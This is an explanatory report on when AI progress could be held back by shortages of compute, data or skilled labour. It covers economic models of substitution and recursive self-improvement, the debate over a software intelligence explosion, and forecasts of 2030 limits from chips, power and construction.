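# Estimating when AI development becomes bottlenecked by compute, data or skilled labour

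## What counts as a bottleneck

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) requires computing power, training data and skilled labour, and any of these can run short. Economists, research groups and AI companies try to estimate when a shortage will start to raise costs or hold back progress. Their answers differ partly because they mean different things by a shortage. In the strict sense, a bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the others produces little progress. An input can be expensive or slow to grow without being a bottleneck.

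### What compute, data and labour do

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed text through the function, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to improve later predictions. (A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word.) Data is the material the model is trained on. Compute is the computing power that does the arithmetic. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, or in chips, and they often convert different chips into an equivalent number of H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Skilled staff choose the design, assemble the data, write the software, choose which experiments to run, and interpret the results.

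Compute has several uses, and an estimate that fits one can be badly wrong for another. Training compute goes into the final training of a model that the developer releases or uses. Experiment compute covers trial runs and research, including small models that test an idea and large ones that are never released. Inference compute runs a finished model for customers or for the developer's own research.

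Final training runs account for the smaller part of spending on research and development (R&D) compute, though outsiders tend to focus on them because they produce the named models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 with figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although OpenAI's budget of about $5 billion was more than twenty times that of either of the others. Final runs probably had a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

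Training compute and total research compute can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5. But the research group Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who looked only at the final training runs might have mistaken the fall for a compute shortage.

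Labour and compute have also become harder to separate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now direct and review code written by Claude, its AI model. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) cites company figures showing that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work since August 2026 and plays some part in more than 90% of it. Because Claude runs on inference compute, a company can partly make up for a shortage of researchers by buying more chips, but a chip shortage also reduces the research labour available to it.

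*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system's capabilities as depending on training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles if better methods halve that compute. These gains come from researchers, the AI systems that assist them (and the inference compute those systems run on), and the compute used for experiments.

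A shortage of training compute or good data directly holds back the next model. A shortage of experiment compute, or of people with the research judgement that AI agents may lack, slows the discovery of better methods, which affects models later. The damage depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Researchers disagree about data. Cunningham and colleagues cite several works that predict a lack of good data will limit capabilities, and one that finds most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data.

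### Why developers scale up

Developers keep buying more of these inputs because the returns have been unusually predictable. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

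L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the input that grows, L∞ is a floor that scaling cannot get below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. For language models α is often small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. Developers therefore plan to multiply their inputs rather than add fixed amounts, and their demand can outgrow the supply of almost any input.

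*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states that the scaling law for one input holds only while the others are plentiful. A small model cannot learn everything in a huge body of text, and a huge model trained on little text has many undertrained parameters. Developers therefore increase model size and data together, and the compute required grows with the product of the two. The exponents come from experiments and need not carry over from one setting to another. Loss is also not the same as ability, though the two have moved together fairly regularly. Cunningham and colleagues note that each multiplication of training compute by a given factor has added a roughly constant amount to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability across many benchmarks.

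Much of what early AI scaling needed already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text were in digital form. By its figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Growth on that scale uses up the spare supply that made it easy, which raises the question of shortages.

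### Exhaustion, cost and slowdown

People who say that compute or data will "run out" in a given year may mean any of three events. An input reaches the exhaustion threshold when demand for it equals the entire existing stock or the most that producers can make. It reaches the cost threshold when further growth in its use raises its price. It reaches the slowdown threshold when its scarcity slows AI progress. Slowdowns vary in severity, and a bottleneck in the strict sense is the most severe kind.

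Forecasters easily shift from one of these to another. In the early 2020s CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in the compute used for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would soon slow. Its reasons included the expense of training, which belongs to the cost threshold, and the limited supply of AI chips, which belongs to exhaustion. The forecast was about compute growth, not AI progress, and AI systems can keep improving through better methods while compute grows more slowly.

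Compute in 2026 is an example where the dates fall years apart. The cost threshold came first. Epoch AI found in May that GPU-hour prices, the rent for an hour on an AI chip, had risen by about 30% that year. Several frontier developers also told Albergotti (2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*) that they feared they had bought too little compute.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they were still far from exhausting it. In the paper's illustration, the two companies start at 20%, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five, after which their compute could grow little faster than the world's total. Other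 firms are using the remaining compute and the leaders have to outbid them, which is one reason prices can rise long before the stock runs out.

As for the slowdown threshold, Epoch AI expects progress to suffer eventually, but it expects no "wall" even when the leaders have no room left to grow. With constant spending, the stock of chips would still grow for years, the chips would improve, and companies could train new models on a fixed amount of compute. Another Epoch AI analysis argues that AI progress would slow because scarcer compute would make it harder to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and because training compute would at some point have to grow more slowly too.

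No such slowdown was visible in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has been rising faster since April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Chip rents and the pace of progress rose in the same year.

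### A worked example of the cost threshold

Prices rise whenever demand grows faster than supply, even if nothing runs out. Suppose that at constant prices, buyers would want 4 times as much compute each year as the year before, and sellers would offer 2.6 times as much. These rates loosely resemble those of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold that year and that the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024.

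The example also uses invented price elasticities. A price elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed. Here the elasticity is 0.5 for supply, so a 1% price rise increases the compute offered for sale by 0.5%, and −1 for demand, so the same rise cuts purchases by 1%.

Write p for the change in the natural logarithm of the price. Demand then grows by ln 4 − p and supply by ln 2.6 + 0.5p, both in logarithms. The market clears when the two are equal:

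ln 4 − p = ln 2.6 + 0.5p

p = ln(4/2.6) / 1.5 ≈ 0.431 / 1.5 ≈ 0.287

Since e^0.287 is about 1.33, the price rises by about 33%. The quantity of compute grows threefold, because the higher price brings in some extra supply and deters some demand. Anyone willing to pay the new price can still buy. But buyers together get a quarter less compute than they would have bought at the old price, and whether AI progress slows depends on what they give up.

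The result depends on the invented numbers. If both elasticities are half as large, meaning that chip makers and buyers respond less to price, the price rises by 78% instead of 33%. So the closeness of 33% to the actual rise in 2026 confirms nothing. Different elasticities can also produce the same price. With 1 for supply and −0.5 for demand, the price again rises by 33%, but compute grows about 3.5 times instead of 3, and buyers forgo much less of it.

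### Why the thresholds are out of sight

The cost threshold depends on the market price, which is often public, and on the demand that would have existed at last year's price, which is not. Even a flat rental price may be a sign of scarcity, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

Estimating when a resource will run out requires counting it, and the counts are imprecise. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million are in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two quarters. Estimates of how much of Google's and Meta's compute serves frontier AI, rather than advertising or cloud customers, are largely guesswork. Future production can only be forecast, and algorithmic progress keeps changing how much compute a given ability requires.

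The slowdown threshold is the hardest to find because it requires comparing the actual rate of progress with the unobserved rate that more of the scarce input would have allowed. Progress can therefore speed up even after the threshold has passed, or slow down for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with a chip shortage that kept the company from progressing even faster.

Staff and compute have grown together, so it is hard to tell from history how much each contributed to progress, or what would have happened with a different mix. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew by a factor of 2–3 a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total stock of chips grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. They found no data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference compute, little on the training compute of models since 2024, and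 only inconclusive evidence on whether labour can replace experiment compute. They suggest that a company could test this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive.

Access to a company's own records is of limited help in identifying bottlenecks. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it said it was not confident in the result. Readers also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

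Safety planners want to know when a bottleneck will begin because the rate at which progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks grow, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would change forecasts of what AI agents can do. A planner who mistakes a rise in chip prices for such a slowdown will count on extra time they may not have.

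## Economic models of when one input holds back the others

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, and the debate over AI bottlenecks has borrowed it.

### The production function

A production function turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), applied to AI research, is:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

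F is research effort, the amount of useful research a company does in a given period. K is the compute it has for research, and L is its labour, human or automated. Each is a multiple of its present level, so K = L = F = 1 today.

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At today's levels, 1% more compute adds γ% to research effort, and 1% more labour adds (1 − γ)%. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a cost-minimising company will cut its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

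When ρ = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. When ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), in which more labour always raises output, though by less and less. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so F can never exceed a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × K. At the extreme, σ is 0 and the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

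With ρ = −0.4 (so σ is about 0.71), γ = 0.5, and labour and compute both starting at 1, a tenfold increase in labour alone raises research effort to ((10^(−0.4) + 1)/2)^(−2.5), or about 2.4 times its starting level. A hundredfold increase raises it to 3.9 times, and unlimited labour to 5.7 times. After the hundredfold increase, compute is a bottleneck in the strict sense, because another 1% of labour adds only 0.14% to research effort, while 1% more compute adds 0.86%.

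Small changes in ρ matter little at first and enormously later. With γ still at 0.5 and compute unchanged, research effort rises to these multiples of today's:

| Labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

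A thousandfold increase in research labour is plausible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Depending on ρ, that increase might speed up research about fivefold or about thirtyfold. The gain would probably be smaller, because the automated researchers would run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

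### A number borrowed from manufacturing

The dispute over ρ concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that this acceleration would last only until researchers ran short of compute for experiments. How soon that happens depends on σ, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. As a guide, it used the value of 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that the acceleration would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

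Epoch AI noted that specialised software libraries, and later language models, had already automated much of the programming in research without an explosion of scientific progress. Among the software fields it compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each increasing about 3–4-fold a year, which suggests that growth in compute helps to drive software progress. Epoch AI called all of this evidence low in quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more.

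Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wrote that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With γ at 0.5, these estimates imply that extra labour could speed up AI software progress by at most a factor of 2 to 100, depending on ρ. He gave several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research.

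His most solid objection is that studies of ρ often draw on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while the argument about AI applies their results to a change of a thousandfold or more. Economists chose the CES form largely for its convenient mathematics, and nobody has tested it over so wide a range. This is a reason to distrust the estimates of ρ used in the argument, but it does not show whether the true value is higher or lower.

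Davidson also points out that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms redesign production around whatever input has become abundant. Firms take years to do that, but he thinks AI systems doing research might need only days or weeks because they think fast. That is plausible if the redesign mostly takes thought, but if finding better ways to do research takes many experiments, the shortage of compute would slow the redesign too.

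Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey of AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The survey is weak evidence because it included only eight researchers.

Davidson bases his own range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, mainly on the maximum speed-up that abundant research talent could produce. If ρ were −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as it is now. He finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30, because such researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the failures early and optimise every layer of the software. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that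 a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

The ceiling also depends on γ, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 if γ is 0.3 and about 2.4 if γ is 0.7, so two people who agree on σ could still disagree about the ceiling by a factor of eight.

Davidson's conclusion is closer to Epoch AI's than the argument might suggest. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects any compute bottleneck to appear in the later stages. Present-day data will not easily settle the matter, because a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by similar amounts under both views: 2.4 using Epoch AI's value and 2.8 to 3.2 using Davidson's.

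### Raw compute or large experiments

Critics of the borrowed number also argue that it fits poorly with the history of AI research. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the labour in frontier AI research by perhaps three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs had been equally important in 2012, 1% more compute would now add less than 0.03% to research effort, and companies would hardly spend billions on it. If, with the same ρ, the two inputs are equally important now, extra researchers would have added almost nothing in 2012. Neither result seems right, and research did not stall in between.

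Companies buy much more compute per researcher than they used to, partly because compute has become far cheaper relative to wages. That would have happened even if compute and researchers were complements (σ below 1). But in that case, compute's share of their budgets should have shrunk as it got cheaper, and there is little sign that it did.

The sceptics' best answer is to let K stand for the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because small experiments may reveal little about which methods work at the scale of the largest models. Suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of the largest training run. The maximum number of such experiments is then 100 times the company's research compute divided by the compute of that run. If both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of them than before. Compute can therefore grow by many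 orders of magnitude while K stays flat, and companies must keep buying chips to run the same number of informative experiments.

Davidson replied that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. But the world total may be the wrong measure. A company that multiplies both its largest run and its research budget by a hundred can still run as many experiments at 1% of its largest run's scale as before, even as its rivals fall behind, so the historical record fits either view.

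There is some evidence that large experiments matter. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the literature and ran small tests of their own. They found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better. They call the evidence mixed. They interpret the limited data as showing that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the one direct attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' own data. Its results are also mixed,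 with compute and labour estimated to be substitutes when the input is total research compute, but near-perfect complements when it is frontier-scale experiments.

### From a single period to a feedback loop

The CES function describes one period at a time. Over many periods, two other effects also matter. Better methods make AI systems more capable, and these systems then help with research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.

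Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* combined these forces in a model from the economist Charles Jones. If A is software efficiency and F is research effort, then:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one moment. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if this ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

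The best data came from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers record the gain from every change. Epoch AI estimated a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but too uncertain to rule out a true value above it. Its median estimates for four other fields, including computer vision, were above 1, though each was based on a single growth rate. Epoch AI also warned that the calculation treats labour as the only input, so it overstates the case for an explosion if experiments are needed too.

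Cunningham and colleagues built a model in 2026 with room for the missing inputs. They draw AI research as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The elasticities along a loop multiply, and separate loops add. In the basic version, algorithmic efficiency affects its own improvement in two ways. The direct effect reflects how past discoveries make new ones harder or easier. The other path, which they call the core loop, runs from efficiency to AI capabilities and from capabilities back to the rate of improvement. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in staff or compute, if:

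direct effect + (efficiency → capabilities) × (capabilities → improvement) > 1

In a hypothetical example, the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%. If a 1% gain in capabilities then raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress fades unless the company keeps adding people or chips. If it raises the rate by 1.4% instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Because the two elasticities in the core loop are multiplied together, a shortage that brings either one close to zero leaves the loop with almost no effect, however large the other is.

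### How each input can weaken the loop

Three inputs can limit how much AI capabilities contribute to further AI improvement. If AI agents can do most research tasks but lack the judgement for the rest, human labour limits the pace, and better agents add less and less. If researchers can generate ideas much faster than they can test them, experiment compute sets the limit. If a company has too little inference compute to run many copies of a more capable model, that model contributes little extra research.

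Some direct evidence suggests that spending more on inference soon stops helping. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their performance roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' returns diminished much less. The study covered only one narrow task, and the curve for the agents came from a single run.

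Data and training compute act on the other arrow, from efficiency to capabilities. Without enough good data, a better algorithm may have too little to learn from. For training compute, T, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capabilities equal the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. With A and T both at 10, capabilities are 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capabilities to 400. In this example, automated researchers could invent much better algorithms, but capabilities would not rise until there were enough chips to use them.

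Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress paid off mainly at large scale, which makes it a serious possibility that limited compute would hold back further algorithmic progress. But the pattern may also reflect what companies were looking for. They expected to have ever more compute, so they had little reason to search for methods that do well on a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems might start looking for such methods.

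Even with enough of every input, progress can stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55%, a gain of about 1.8 times. Improving that process alone can never yield more than a 2 times gain. This calculation is equivalent to a CES function with ρ = −1. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI agents help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making code run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

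The loop can also partly relieve its own bottlenecks, because more capable models earn more revenue, which buys chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in an extended version of the model but leave them out of their calibration, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To compare the model with the real world, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as requiring the product of three numbers to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. The second is the increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third, about 6.5, is the gain in ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm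 of efficiency. They estimate it from the effect of training compute on ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capabilities in the same way.

The missing second number, how much each ECI point adds to research effort, must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. If efficiency triples, the ECI rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. But ideas have also become harder to find, and with a return to research of 1, effort must triple to keep up the pace. Seven points that each add about 15%, compounded, are just enough to triple it.

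The observed figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, with the later Claude Opus 4.8. The two are 16 points apart. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at the start of that period were not clearly above zero, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9 times, and progress would not sustain itself.

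The 9% per point is probably too high as an average. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only about 2–4% per point. Human labour is also only one part of research effort, so a gain in engineers' productivity raises the total by less. The fourfold figure also comes from the documentation of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points end at Opus 4.8.

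On the other hand, the average may understate the current effect of an extra point. That effect seems to be rising, so averaging over all 16 points makes it hard to see how much the last few contributed.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an estimate from a study of pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%. So the finding that progress is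 not yet self-sustaining depends on growth rates that nobody outside the companies knows well.

Another calculation supports "not yet" more strongly. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the effect of an ECI point on research effort equals the share of R&D spending that goes to inference for research, multiplied by a measure of the degree to which better models can substitute for more copies. Older studies estimate this measure at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference for research would have to take up about half of all R&D spending for the effect to reach the 15% threshold. The actual share is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

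In a note for METR, published in July 2026 alongside an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When AI can do only some of the tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which followed in October, gives an estimate that could be seen as more optimistic or more alarming. It divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can do. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much of that work AI does per unit of inference compute. The paper treats the tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 taken from an Epoch AI model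 of automation.

With unlimited AI labour and a fixed human staff, research could speed up by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and over 350 times when it can do 90%. But a company gets close to these limits only if it has enough AI labour, which on a fixed stock of chips requires more efficient models. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs AI to keep taking on more tasks and models to keep getting more efficient, and the slower of the two limits how fast research accelerates.

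From past trends, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research input raises the ceiling about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. Both must at least double for AI progress to accelerate, so efficiency only just meets the condition. When he varied the model's inputs over the range of published evidence, progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. He stresses that the 49% is not a probability.

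This result is compatible with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the loop is strong enough today, with AI doing part of the research. Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if the trends continued and the share of tasks that only humans can do kept shrinking.

In his simulations, learning the true value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs. Learning the rate at which AI becomes more efficient would remove 45%, and his sources' estimates of that rate range from about 1.1 to 3.2 times a year. But σ here measures how well research tasks substitute for one another and AI labour for human labour. The model omits experiment compute, the input that Epoch AI and Davidson were arguing about, although Tadepalli names it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

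## Forecasts from the supply of chips, power and construction

Economic models can show how a shortage of compute would affect AI research, but not when it will happen. To estimate that, forecasters count what compute depends on: chip factories, memory, power stations, buildings and the people who build them. They work out how large a training run or stock of chips these could support in a given year, and compare that with what AI developers are likely to want.

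### From a growth trend to a ceiling

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and later forecasts followed its approach. It first estimated demand. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of fourfold growth would multiply that by 4^6, or about 4,100, giving a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

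Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Those chips, with their cooling and supporting equipment, needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

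US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. If that grew by 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI expected uses other than AI to take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It assumed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of this and devote 80% of its share to a single training run. That would give the run about 8 GW, a little more than the 6 GW required.

A forecaster repeats this for every input and takes the lowest ceiling, because chips are useless without power and power is useless without chips.

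Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the forecast, because AI gets whatever capacity other uses leave. If data-centre capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, and nothing else changed, AI would get about 12 GW and the largest run could draw about 3 GW. At 20% a year, the largest run could draw about 16 GW.

Epoch AI gave each assumption a low, a middle and a high value and ran a simulation that drew at random from these ranges. It also linked some of the draws. Fast growth in chip production tends to go with fast growth in power, for example, because the same investment pays for both. These links affect the forecast. Suppose that power and chips each have a 70% chance of allowing a run of a given size. The chance that both allow it is 49% if they are independent and 70% if they always move together. A forecaster who uses only the middle estimate for each input will usually overestimate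 the largest run that all the inputs allow.

### The ceilings for 2030

Besides power and chips, the study covered data and latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of the computation. These are its ranges for the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030:

| Input | Supply available to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
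| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | limited by time, not quantity | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until then. It expected power to become the limit first and chips second. Its middle estimate of the largest run that chip supply would allow was 9e29 FLOP.

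Packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside the processor, set the chip ceiling. Epoch AI expected the supply of both to grow by 30–100% a year. It did not expect a shortage of the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut the processors, because the H100s due in 2024 would need only about 5% of the capacity for their generation of chips.

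Latency limits training because a model learns from its data in batches. Each batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back before the next can start, and bigger models have more layers. Developers can enlarge the batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches teach the model little more. A company can therefore fit only so many batches into a training run of, say, nine months, however many chips it owns.

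The data range is wide partly because of how data converts into compute. Epoch AI assumed that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and that developers use 20 tokens per parameter, so compute is proportional to the square of the number of tokens. A 50-fold uncertainty in the stock of data therefore becomes a more than thousandfold uncertainty in FLOP.

All these figures are exhaustion thresholds, and they don't show whether anyone would pay for a run that large. Epoch AI put the cost of the necessary chips at hundreds of billions of dollars. The assumption that a company would put 80% of its compute into one run is generous. It rests on a simple comparison of training with serving customers, and leaves little room for experiments. Final runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of the three developers that Denain and Wu examined. If a company gave one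 run 20% of its power instead of 80%, the ceiling in gigawatts would fall by three quarters.

In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI forecast AI's demand for power. They expected the largest training runs to draw 4–16 GW by 2030, a range that includes the earlier figure of 6 GW. They also expected AI's total power capacity in the United States to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW, well above the 30 GW that the 2024 study had estimated would be available for AI. But the forecast extends trends in developers' demand, so it does not establish that the grid could supply that much power.

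### Lead times

Developers can raise most of these limits if they spend enough money early enough. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power stations too. Delays are harder to reduce with money. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new US power plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line took about ten.

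Epoch AI later built a forecast around such delays. It estimated how long a developer has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
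| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

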